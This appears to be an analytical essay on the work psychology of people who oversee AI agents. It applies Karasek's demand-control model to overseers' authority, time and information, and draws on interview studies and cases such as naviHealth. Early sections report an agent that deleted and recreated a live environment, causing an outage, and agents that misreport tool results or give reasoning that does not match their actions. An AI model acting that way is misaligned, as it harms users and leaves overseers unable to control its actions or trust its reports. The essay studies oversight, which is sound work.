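# Human overseers held responsible for AI agents they cannot meaningfully control

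## What overseers of AI agents do and what they answer for

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with tools. It may search files, write and run code, send messages or change the settings of a live system. Organisations that use agents usually name a person, the overseer, to watch the agent's work and to approve, correct or stop it. The overseer often answers for the result too. The psychology of work is as relevant as computer science or law to understanding how much control overseers have and how having little control affects their checking.

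A developer who uses an agent to write a change to Linux, the open-source operating system, must personally add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding it because only a human can legally certify where the code came from. However large the change, the developer must also review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for the contribution.

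An incident at Amazon in December 2025 illustrates what answering for an agent can mean when something breaks. According to PC Gamer, which drew on Financial Times reporting, engineers let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening, and the agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent was Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool. Amazon rejected this account and attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because an agent can only delete what someone has allowed it to delete, and Amazon's explanation blames whoever set the permissions. The company's added safeguards included mandatory peer review, which requires a second person to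 approve access to live systems.

### From checking an output to overseeing an agent

People were signing for AI work before agents became common. Some British social workers use transcription tools that turn a recorded conversation into a case note. *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, interviewed 39 of them from 17 local authorities. According to CASCAIDr's commentary on the study (2026), the worker must sign off the text before anything can move forward in the tools. CASCAIDr is an advice organisation for social care. Some workers spent an hour on the check and others skimmed the note in minutes. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reported the institute's warning that workers could face professional or legal repercussions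 for inaccuracies. The social worker's exposure resembles the developer's, but the checking is simpler because there is one document and the worker was present at the conversation it describes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the overseer's task has grown. Overseers of older predictive systems judged a single score or classification, whereas an agent takes a long series of intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Some of these actions, such as editing a file or making a payment, have effects that a correct final answer does not undo. An agent may also call a tool with the wrong parameters or misreport what the tool returned, and later steps then build on the mistake. Its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. Testing beforehand gives limited protection because developers build agents to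 find their own route to a goal, and nobody can list all the routes. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and contains no new measurements of overseers, but others have raised the same worry about speed. In November 2026, Roda wrote in *When nobody checks the work* that documented incidents over the past year had shown AI tools generating or applying changes faster than people can check or fully understand them.

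In a later statement about a second incident, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. That engineer could have doubted the advice before acting on it, whereas in the Financial Times's account of the December outage, no person came between the tool's output and the live system.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, describe oversight as a deliberate and often explicitly assigned activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and outputs. They intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for action to reduce a risk. Oversight therefore has to mean more than proofreading, and monitoring without the ability to intervene does not meet this definition.

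### Four forms of oversight work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who oversee AI agents in their work. Most other research on oversight has either given people artificial checking tasks or argued from theory. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each, and covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent ran. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work from the transcripts.

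Developers first exercise control before handing over a task, by limiting what the agent can do and telling it about the project. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file of base instructions and regarded it as his most important asset. Others left the default settings alone. One developer had little choice, since another team had set up the agent and had probably picked the model too. Several participants felt they had little control over how an agent worked, whatever they configured.

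Next, the developer and agent draft a plan together, and the developer breaks the work into pieces small enough to test separately, sometimes writing the crucial lines by hand. One participant learned to do this after an agent left alone on a project made an important technical decision in one part and, hours later, a conflicting one in another. It is hard to judge how much detail to include, because the agent fills gaps badly when the plan has too little, but a developer who spells out too much might as well have written the code.

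Participants did little live monitoring, the activity that "oversight" most readily suggests. They glanced at logs, if they looked at all, and noticed trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway worked poorly, and one developer found he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that participants watched so little because the tasks were small. On production software, participants mostly delegated jobs that took an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute.

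Later review took up most of the interviews. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. For prototypes, participants happily let agents run with little scrutiny. Review was slow because they had not written the code and understood it only superficially, and because each correction might alter other parts, so that they had to read everything again. They coped with shortcuts:

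- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and outputs for anything odd.
- On unfamiliar ground, they trusted the agent.

One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". This would satisfy a rule that equates oversight with reading, but it is hard to see what he could have objected to, given how new he was to Go. One researcher saw the shortcuts as risky corner-cutting, and another saw them as a way of coping. They eventually agreed to call them necessary adaptations to a workload that nobody could review in full.

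It is unclear how widely these findings apply. The researchers recruited 12 of the 17 developers from Microsoft, their own employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made people at other firms reluctant to talk. Most of the developers had generous budgets and early access to new tools. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that the division into four forms also partly reflects their interview questions, which went through the work chronologically. More importantly for any argument about quality, the evidence is self-reported, and nobody counted the errors the developers caught or let through.

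The interviews are also more than a year old, and practice has changed since. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes the well-known programmer Robert C. Martin, who announced in July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He would have lost the productivity he wanted from them if he had read it, so he relied on tests and constraints instead. In terms of the four forms, this moved his effort from reading to limits and automatic checks. Seemann adds that Martin has since retreated from part of this approach. Working with agents has also become a large part of many people's jobs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

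### In the loop and on the loop

Some overseers must approve each action, while others watch and may step in. The first are usually called "humans in the loop" and the second "humans on the loop", though writers use these labels loosely and often interchangeably. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

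If the overseer does nothing, a system that needs approval stops, but one that allows thirty seconds for a veto proceeds. A widely used scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, although the human's causal role differs in kind and the machine doesn't just gain slightly more authority. The Linux developer's approval is required, however routinely he signs. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the Amazon engineers at most had a chance to intervene, and none of them used it.

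People on the loop can act at different times. Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous when the overseer can step in before a decision takes effect, and asynchronous when the overseer reviews past decisions and can only change future ones. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits on what the agent may do beforehand and revise them from experience. The developers' four forms fit this scheme fairly well, although this is an inference that neither paper makes. A deny list that a developer keeps updating is anticipatory, and live monitoring is synchronous. Later review is a gate if the code cannot be used until it is reviewed, and asynchronous if the code is already running. Joint planning is a gate whenever the agent has to wait for an agreed plan.

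As users gain experience, many stop approving each action and instead step in when something seems wrong. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models. According to a summary that CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, circulated to its members, about 20% of new users' Claude Code sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with more than 40% among experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. We can't tell from these counts whether experienced users oversee better or worse than beginners, because the counts don't include the errors that either group missed.

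Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on everything would not qualify. Employers use the term more broadly, and their usage matters more for questions about blame, because a person can hold the title and the responsibility without being able to reduce the risks. The same person may also combine several roles. A developer may set the agent's goal, authorise its actions and then be expected to judge the whole run from outside. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable. They argue that taking part keeps the person engaged and familiar with the work but may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs.

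### The argument in five steps

Two established models of work stress make predictions about jobs like these. Robert Karasek's demand-control model predicts the most harm where demands are high and workers have little say over their work. The effort-reward imbalance model attributes harm to a lasting mismatch between what people put into a job and the pay, esteem and security they get back. Both models concern the health of workers in general, so applying them to the quality of AI oversight requires a further claim, that conditions which harm overseers also make their oversight worse. Faas and colleagues make that claim, drawing on a different body of theory about work design. They studied eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students, and they treat poor work design as itself a way for oversight to fail. The longer chain below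 is an inference from the stress models, and no study has established it as a whole.

1. Overseeing agents makes high demands. Demands are the load a job puts on a person: pace, volume, difficulty, interruptions and conflicting requirements. The overseer has to follow many steps, judge them against a goal and usually get other work done too.
2. Many overseers have little latitude, meaning the authority, time and information they would need to change what an agent does. Someone may have every right to reject a change and no time to read it.
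3. Accountability without latitude adds to the load. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. Overseers who expect blame for errors they could not have prevented cannot work the worry away by trying harder. (Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person caught in this position is a "moral crumple zone".)
4. The overseer then either suffers strain, such as exhaustion, anxiety or ill health, or withdraws effort. Withdrawal can be hard to see from outside, because the approvals keep coming while the examination behind them has stopped. The effort-reward model supplies a second route to the same place: an error that an overseer catches leaves little trace, and one that slips through may be all that anyone remembers.
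5. Strain and withdrawal both lower oversight quality, which is how often an overseer stops what should be stopped and lets through what should pass. Giving overseers more latitude should therefore raise it.

The final prediction could come true even if the stress theory behind it were wrong. Even a calm reviewer will miss more defects in a thousand-line change when given two minutes than when given an hour. Better results from overseers with more time would therefore fit both the five steps and this simpler explanation. Separating the two requires a narrower comparison, such as one between overseers who have the same material, time and power to stop the agent, but only some of whom expect to be blamed for errors that none of them could have seen.

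## The demand-control model: high demands with little say

Demands and latitude, the first two steps of the argument, come from a model of work stress that originally had only these two factors. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, proposed it partly to resolve a puzzle in earlier survey research. Executives and assembly-line workers could both have stressful jobs, yet executives were more satisfied with theirs. Researchers had studied either pressure at work or freedom and skill, but rarely both together. Karasek argued that the effect of pressure depends on what a worker can do about it. Demands make people ready to act, a state he compared to potential energy. Someone who is free to choose a response uses up this energy by acting. If the job allows no useful response, the energy may turn into mental strain.

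### Demands, latitude and four kinds of job

The demands in the model are psychological, so heavy lifting does not count. The American questionnaire that Karasek used had seven items on demands: working fast, working hard, having a great deal to do, having too little time, having an excessive amount of work, having no time to finish, and facing conflicting demands.

Decision latitude is a worker's potential control over their tasks and conduct during the working day. It has two parts. Decision authority covers freedom in how to work, the number of decisions the job allows, participation in those decisions, and a say over what happens. Skill discretion covers whether the work needs a high level of skill, new learning and creativity, and whether it avoids repetition. Karasek added the two parts into one score because they usually go together (their correlation was 0.48 in the American data).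 He thought highly skilled work with little authority was rare, and gave lumber grading as an example. Overseeing an AI agent may be another, because judging an agent's code can take years of training, while somebody else decides how much code arrives for review and when it has to ship.

Ideally, Karasek wrote, demands and latitude would rise together, so that "authority is commensurate with responsibility". In the American survey the correlation between the two was only 0.11, so many people had heavy demands and little say. He also warned against asking workers about "responsibility", because their answers mix up how demanding their job is with how much they can decide. The word is just as ambiguous for overseers, who may be "responsible for" an AI agent with or without the power to stop it.

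Jobs fall into four kinds, depending on whether demands and latitude are each high or low. The occupations below come from *Demand/Control Model* (2011), a later account of the model in the encyclopaedia of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. *Work-related stress and psychosomatic medicine* (Nakao, 2010) gives similar predictions for strain.

| Kind of job | Demands | Latitude | Predicted strain | Predicted learning | Typical occupations |
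|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-strain | High | Low | Highest | Little | Assemblers, inspectors, freight handlers, waiters |
| Active | High | High | Average | Greatest | Lawyers, physicians, engineers, managers |
| Passive | Low | Low | Average | Loss of existing skills | Billing clerks, janitors |
| Low-strain | Low | High | Below average | In between | Repairmen, foresters, natural scientists |

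The model predicts strain and learning separately. Strain rises with demands and falls with latitude. Learning needs both a challenge and the freedom to deal with it. In an active job, a worker meets a problem, chooses a way of handling it and keeps the method if it works, so he can take on more the next time. A passive job offers few problems and few choices. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, people in passive jobs gradually lose skills they once had, and over time also seem to withdraw from leisure and political activities outside work. It suggests that some of them have learned helplessness from a series of jobs in which their initiatives got nowhere.

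Johnson and Hall later added a third dimension, social support from colleagues and supervisors. They predicted the greatest harm in jobs with high demands, low latitude and isolation, a combination known as "iso-strain". The evidence on social support is less consistent than the evidence on latitude, and the ILO Encyclopaedia notes that social relations at work can increase a person's arousal as well as reduce it.

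### The original evidence

Karasek tested the model on national surveys of employed men in the United States in 1972 and in Sweden, where interviewers spoke to the same workers in 1968 and 1974. He left out women because housework complicated the relationship between their jobs and their mental health. This was a serious omission because, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, women with little control at work also tend to face higher demands, which makes women several times as likely as men to hold high-strain jobs.

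In both countries, exhaustion and depression were most common in jobs that combined high demands with low decision latitude. By Karasek's estimates, 43% of American men in the most strained tenth of jobs had relatively severe symptoms of depression, compared with 17% in the least strained tenth. In Sweden, the figures for exhaustion were 49% and 20%. These symptoms were measured by questions about mood, nerves and sleep, not by a doctor's diagnosis. Swedish men in high-strain jobs also took more tranquillisers and sleeping pills and more days of sick leave. Between 1968 and 1974, symptoms tended to increase among men whose jobs became more strained and to decrease among men whose jobs became less strained.

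Men in passive jobs were not markedly more exhausted or depressed, but they were unusually dissatisfied. Karasek therefore warned against reading his results as a case for simply reducing demands. He thought giving workers more latitude could improve their mental health without cutting output.

### Does control protect people from demands?

Control could help in two ways. It might make people better off by a fixed amount, however busy they are, or it might also make each additional demand less harmful. An equation separates these possibilities:

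strain = b0 + b1·D + b2·C + b3·D×C

D stands for demands, C for control (decision latitude), and b0 for strain when both are zero. In both versions of the model, b1 should be positive, because demands add to strain, and b2 should be negative, because control reduces it. One more unit of demand changes strain by b1 + b3·C. If b3 is zero, that amount is the same for everybody, and the effects of demands and control add up. If b3 is negative, an extra demand does less harm to people with more control, which researchers call buffering.

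Suppose an employer doubles the number of agents each overseer supervises. In the additive version of the model, the extra load harms an overseer with plenty of latitude as much as one with none, although the overseer with latitude was less strained to begin with. In the buffering version, the extra load harms the overseer with latitude less.

Karasek described his model as an interaction, but he preferred a "relative excess" form, in which strain equals demands minus latitude. This form is additive, with b1 equal to 1, b2 to −1 and b3 to zero. A finding that b3 is zero would therefore refute buffering but leave the simplest statement of the model intact. Karasek acknowledged that data often cannot distinguish the additive form from an interaction, and he found only moderate evidence of any interaction beyond addition. *Occupational stress in interaction* criticizes the model for giving no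 clear reason to prefer one interaction term over another. In its data, from two samples of nursing-home employees, only the multiplied term, D×C, gave consistent results.

Reviews have supported the additive version much more consistently than the buffering version. Van Der Doef and Maes (1999), in *The Job Demand-Control(-Support) model and psychological well-being*, covered 63 samples from the model's first two decades. They found considerable support for the claim that workers in high-strain jobs have the lowest well-being, and less consistent support for buffering. De Lange and colleagues (2003), in *The Very Best of the Millennium*, examined 45 longitudinal studies, of which only 19 met all their quality standards. These 19 gave good evidence that working conditions affect later well-being, but only modest support for a special effect of high demands combined with low control. Häusser,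 Mojzisch and colleagues (2010), in *Ten years on*, reviewed another 83 studies. They almost always found additive effects on general well-being when the sample was large enough, but very weak evidence of buffering.

Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu (2021), in *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands, Resources*, later pooled 77 samples with more than 141,000 people and found almost no meaningful interaction between demands and control. Huth and Chung-Yan (2023), in *Quantifying the Evidence for the Absence of the Job Demands and Job*, used Bayesian methods, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, not just fail to find one. They found strong evidence that the interaction is absent, and longitudinal studies did not change the result.

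Zou, Zhou and Williams (2022) reported the main opposing result in *In search of the ‘buffering’ effect in the job demands–control model*, a study of about 19,400 British employees. They argued that earlier studies had been too small to detect buffering, and they found a small buffering effect for both job satisfaction and psychological well-being. Their coefficients imply that one extra point of demands, on a five-point scale, lowers well-being by about 0.43 points for employees with the least control and by about 0.30 points, or about 70% as much, for those with the most. Because the employees reported their own demands, control and well-being in a single survey, the result does not show that control caused the difference.

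The pattern may differ for death and long-term health. PsyPost's *Job stressors more likely to cause declines in mental health and death* (2020) describes research by Gonzalez-Mulé in which demanding jobs were associated with worse outcomes when workers had less control. He noted that his measure did not separate demands that people find fulfilling from those that get in their way. This distinction matters because, in the later pooled analysis, he and his colleagues found that the model predicted strain better when the demands were hindrances.

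Buffering may also depend on whether the control matches the demand, an idea known as the matching principle. Van Der Doef and Maes found more support for buffering where the two matched, as did Häusser and colleagues. If so, an overseer with too many approvals to process would benefit from being able to slow or pause the agents, but choosing which days to work from home would do little about the queue. Averages across all kinds of work could hide such an effect. *The Demand-Control Model*, a survey of 2,485 service workers in five sectors, found interactions between demands and control only in particular occupational groups. No one in this literature has tested matched control among AI overseers, so the additive version is the safer assumption for now. It implies that latitude should reduce an overseer's strain but will not make an ever-growing workload harmless.

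Laboratory experiments give the model mixed support. Karasek cited experiments on noise and other stressors to support the idea that lack of control adds to strain. But the ILO Encyclopaedia acknowledges that laboratory tasks can also overload people by requiring too many decisions, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. It gives more weight to studies of real workplaces, most of which favour the model. These studies are more realistic, but they cannot assign people to jobs at random, and people who end up with little control differ from others in many ways.

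### Heart disease and depression

Heart disease is a stricter test of the model than mood, because researchers can take the diagnosis from hospital records. In *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026) pooled 21 studies and found a 14% higher risk among workers with job strain (95% confidence interval 6% to 23%). Only three studies had tested for a multiplicative interaction between demands and control, and none found a significant one. Workers with job strain who were also isolated had a 46% higher risk, but that figure comes from two studies.

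Much of the dispute is about how researchers determine who has a strained job. Most ask the workers, but someone who is already anxious or unwell may describe the same job more bleakly. Others use a job-exposure matrix, a table that gives each occupation a typical score for demands and control. In the analysis by Bonde and colleagues, the excess risk was 18% in studies that relied on workers' own reports and 6% in studies that used a matrix. The 6% figure was statistically compatible with no effect. They concluded that any true effect is small.

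A matrix, however, gives everyone in an occupation the same score, even when two developers oversee the same kind of agent and only one has the power to limit its access. Such errors can hide a real effect. Karasek answered the objection differently, by comparing workers' own accounts with Swedish officials' independent ratings of the skill each occupation required. The two correlated at between 0.64 and 0.69, and his findings were about the same with either measure. He had no comparable check on demands, which are harder to rate from outside. Siegrist and Wege (2020), in *Adverse Psychosocial Work Environments and Depression*, add that researchers can average the answers of a whole work unit or adjust for personality, and that workers' own experience is in any case a core source of information about stress.

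*Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* followed 1.66 million Danish employees, using a matrix to assess job strain, and found a 10% higher risk among those with strain. About 15 in every 10,000 employees developed heart disease each year, so a 10% increase would mean one or two more cases. Risk in the following year was 20% higher both for employees whose job strain had just begun and for those whose strain had just ended. If strain were the only cause, its end should not look as harmful as its start. Changing jobs may itself be stressful, or people may leave demanding jobs because their health is already failing.

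Other reviewers have been more confident. Moretti Anfossi, Ahumada Muñoz and colleagues (2022), in *Work Exposures and Development of Cardiovascular Diseases*, found "sufficient evidence" that job strain raises the risk of heart disease and stroke. They counted how many studies pointed towards harm, whatever the size of the effect, so many small increases in risk could be enough to support that conclusion. Small effects can still matter across a whole population. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Social Isolation, Job Strain, and Cardiovascular Disease Mortality* cites an estimate, from 13 European cohorts, that job strain accounts for 3.4% of coronary heart disease. But heart disease is a weak reason for an individual overseer to worry about job strain.

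The link with depression initially looks stronger. Siegrist and Wege report a Swedish review of 14 studies in which workers with job strain had 1.74 times the odds of later depressive symptoms. Low control appeared to matter more than high demands, for which the results were inconsistent. People in passive jobs also had a higher risk, which goes beyond what the original model predicted.

In *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression*, Madsen, Nyberg and colleagues (2017) studied diagnosed depression instead of symptoms. In six published studies, workers with job strain had 1.77 times the risk of others. In unpublished data on 120,221 people from 14 cohorts, which the researchers analysed according to a plan set in advance, they had 1.27 times the risk. Selective publication may explain part of the gap, although the unpublished data also counted only depression treated in hospital.

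When Madsen and colleagues adjusted for how depressed people had felt at the start, the association almost disappeared, at 1.03. Perhaps people with low mood rate their jobs as worse and later become ill, in which case the job did not cause the illness. But the job may have caused the low mood before the study began, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. Leaving out everyone with marked symptoms at the start gave a figure of 1.25, close to the original but too imprecise to rule out no effect. De Lange and Taris (2004), in *The relationships between work characteristics and mental health*, surveyed workers four times to separate the effect of work on mental health from the reverse effect. They found stronger evidence than earlier research had that work affects strain, but concluded that a one-way model does not fully capture the relationship.

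Social class presents a similar difficulty, because people with little control at work often have less education and lower pay, both of which affect health. Karasek found that the associations rarely fell below two-thirds of their original size after he adjusted for background factors such as education, income and class. Bonde and colleagues accepted only studies that accounted for social position and still found a small association, but few of those studies measured childhood adversity or family history. Some adjustment may also go too far, because having little say over one's work is part of having a low-status job.

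### Two overseers in the model

A developer supervising several coding agents might receive hundreds of requests a day for permission to run commands. Her manager expects her to be careful and to keep the agents busy, while another team controls their settings. She would score near the top on Karasek's questions about demands because she works fast, never finishes and faces conflicting requirements. She has little say over which requests reach her, and most of them are alike. This is a high-strain job, for which the model predicts exhaustion, anxiety and depressed mood, with little learning to compensate. Inspectors, perhaps the closest match in the older research, are also in the high-strain group.

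One of the standard questions, whether the job allows a lot of decisions, would misrepresent her situation, however, because she makes hundreds. Her score for latitude could therefore rise as the requests increase. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a similar problem among top executives and says the model fails where making decisions is itself the main demand. It may also fail for people who approve an agent's actions. A better question for overseers would be whether they could refuse a request, or change what the agent does next, without falling hopelessly behind.

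A man might oversee an AI agent that handles refunds for a retailer. His demands are low, because the agent acts without asking him, weeks pass between serious mistakes, and he has nothing to do while it works. He can stop it with a button but has no part in setting its rules. His latitude is harder to classify, because the button would raise a combined score while the lack of skill in his work would lower it. If the button is all he has, the job is passive, and the model predicts dissatisfaction, roughly average strain and a gradual loss of the skills he once used to handle refunds himself. He would need those skills if the agent failed. If he also investigated doubtful cases and revised the agent's rules, his job would move towards the active group.

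His demands may not even be low. Karasek's questionnaire items cover the pace and volume of work, and they could easily miss the effort of staying attentive to a screen on which almost nothing happens.

Karasek built the model to predict health and learning, and he did not measure mistakes. The developer could be exhausted and still refuse the one dangerous command in a day's requests. The man watching refunds could miss the only error of the month despite being in excellent health.

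## Authority, time and information: what an overseer's latitude consists of

An overseer's latitude has three parts: the authority to change what the agent does, the time to decide whether to use that authority, and information that would reveal a mistake. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. One overseer may spot a harmful action but lack permission to block it. Another may have a stop button but only seconds to decide whether to press it. A third may have the button and all afternoon to decide, but nothing to go on except a summary the agent wrote. Karasek's questionnaire would not distinguish between these cases.

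Counting time as part of latitude is a problem because Karasek counted a shortage of time as a demand. If the same shortage went into both scores, every rushed overseer would have high demands and low latitude, and the model's prediction would be partly true by definition. Separating the amount of work from the power to set its pace avoids this problem. An overseer with a long queue has heavy demands, but she lacks time in the sense relevant to latitude only if requests go ahead before she has looked at them.

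### Two other lists of what overseers need

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and name four conditions a person must meet to achieve it. The overseer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power) and know enough about the situation, including which action would help (epistemic access). She must also be able to decide on an action and carry it through (self-control), and she must want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so a person without causal power is not, even if her job description assigns her that responsibility. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal definitions of responsibility may differ.

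Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, lists four components of its own for AI agents. Users need to know what the system can and cannot do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. The first three make the fourth possible. Passi and Singh argue that the companies building agents put most of their effort into intervention, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done. Passi also worked on the developer interviews described earlier.

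| Part of latitude | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | What to ask the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Causal power | Control, intervention | If you refuse, does anything change? |
| Time | No separate condition | Part of "timely" intervention | Can a request wait until you have checked it? |
| Information | Epistemic access | Knowledge, observation | Could you tell a bad request from a good one? |
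| Outside latitude | Self-control, fitting intentions | None | |

Neither list includes time as a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens other conditions. A person with a few seconds cannot take in the situation, and if the override is available for only a split second, she may not even manage to press the button. This treatment is reasonable, since time is useless by itself. But an employer can give an overseer full authority and complete records, then cancel both by doubling the number of agents she oversees, and a list without time would not reflect that change.

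Self-control and fitting intentions belong to the person more than to the job, so they fall outside latitude. An overseer with all the latitude she could want may still be distracted or indifferent. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that damage self-control, intentions and epistemic access. If low latitude exhausts people, as Karasek's stress model predicts, then a lack of authority, time or information could also weaken self-control and intentions. That link is an inference, and their conceptual paper contains no measurements that could test it.

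### Authority on paper and in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but often little real control of it. Real authority depends on information. A superior always has the right to overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

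In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would turn out very badly for her. She learns enough to judge the projects with probability E, and he does so with probability e. Investigating costs each of them effort. Her best project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected gain is:

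E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − her cost of investigating

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her favourite project. The second covers those in which only he is informed. She then approves whatever he proposes, because choosing for herself might lead her to pick the disastrous project and choosing none would earn her nothing. Suppose she is informed 10% of the time and he is informed 90% of the time. She decides in 10% of cases and he decides in 81%, although she could have overruled him in every one. In the remaining 9%, neither is informed and no project goes ahead. These figures are the same whether his favourite is worth 80% or 30% as much to her as her own, since she gains more from either than from no project.

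An overseer who does not understand an agent's proposal is in much the same position, and the model explains why approving it need not be lazy. But the model does not show that approving is safe, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. An agent that can delete a live system breaks that assumption. If 99 proposals each gain one unit and the hundredth loses 200, approving everything is worse than refusing everything. An overseer who has seen only the good proposals so far has little way of knowing this.

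Authority can also fail when a well-informed overseer is penalized for using it. Something like this happened at naviHealth, a company bought in 2020 by UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. Its algorithm, nH Predict, is a predictive tool, not an agent. It compares older patients with a database of six million others and estimates how many days of nursing-home care each will need after leaving hospital. Case managers ran the algorithm, gathered the medical records and decided whether to press for more days or recommend ending payment. A physician reviewer made the final decision.

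Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022, their patients' stays had to fall within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 the limit was less than 1%. The company measured this across all of a manager's patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101. No rule forbade extending a particular patient's stay, but if one patient needed five extra days, the total would exceed the limit by four days unless other patients left early.

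Former case managers told the reporters that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, lost her job in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to her caseload. She and others said the reviewers denied most of the extensions they requested. Earlier, when staff complained that one reviewer kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the reviewer was not necessarily reading everything they had written. If so, a reviewer with formal authority was overruling case managers without having the information they had.

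UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth used the tool to refuse care or encouraged staff to do so. It said medical directors made the adverse decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and that the target was one of several performance measures. The documents show that the target existed, but how strictly managers enforced it is less certain, because the evidence for that comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous.

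Regulators told insurers that from 2024 they could not rely on software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, the 90% figure cannot be the algorithm's error rate, although it is often quoted as such. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, a judge let part of the suit go ahead in February 2025. Law360 also reported that in March 2026 he ordered the company to disclose records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains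 that the plan documents had promised decisions by clinicians, so the dispute is partly about who had real authority. The case was still unresolved in August 2026, when the plaintiffs opposed the company's late attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

From 2014, a computer system in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a questionnaire, and the profile determined what help they could get. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. While the scheme ran, clerks were free to change a profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This low rate is harder to interpret than the naviHealth target. The clerks may have been too rushed to question the profiles or afraid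 of having to justify a change, but they may also have thought the profiles were right. An override rate alone therefore cannot show whether people had the authority to override in practice.

### Time for a real check

Suppose an agent sends its overseer 120 requests for approval in an eight-hour day, and a real check, one that could end in refusal, takes ten minutes. Checking every request would take 1,200 minutes, 2.5 times the 480 available. An overseer who did nothing else all day could check at most 48 requests, or 40%.

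If the other 72 requests wait for her by default, 360 will have piled up by the end of a five-day week, and clearing them would take another seven and a half days even if no new ones arrived. If they go ahead unchecked by default and she picks her 48 at random, she can expect to catch at most 40% of the harmful requests, however skilled and conscientious she is. She could instead divide her time equally among all the requests, but each would get only four minutes, which is too short for a real check.

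She can do better by choosing well which requests to check. If she spends 30 seconds sorting each request, she uses up an hour and has time left for 42 full checks, six fewer than without sorting. The sorting is worthwhile only if it picks out the dangerous requests. How well she can use her limited time therefore depends on what information she can get about a request in 30 seconds.

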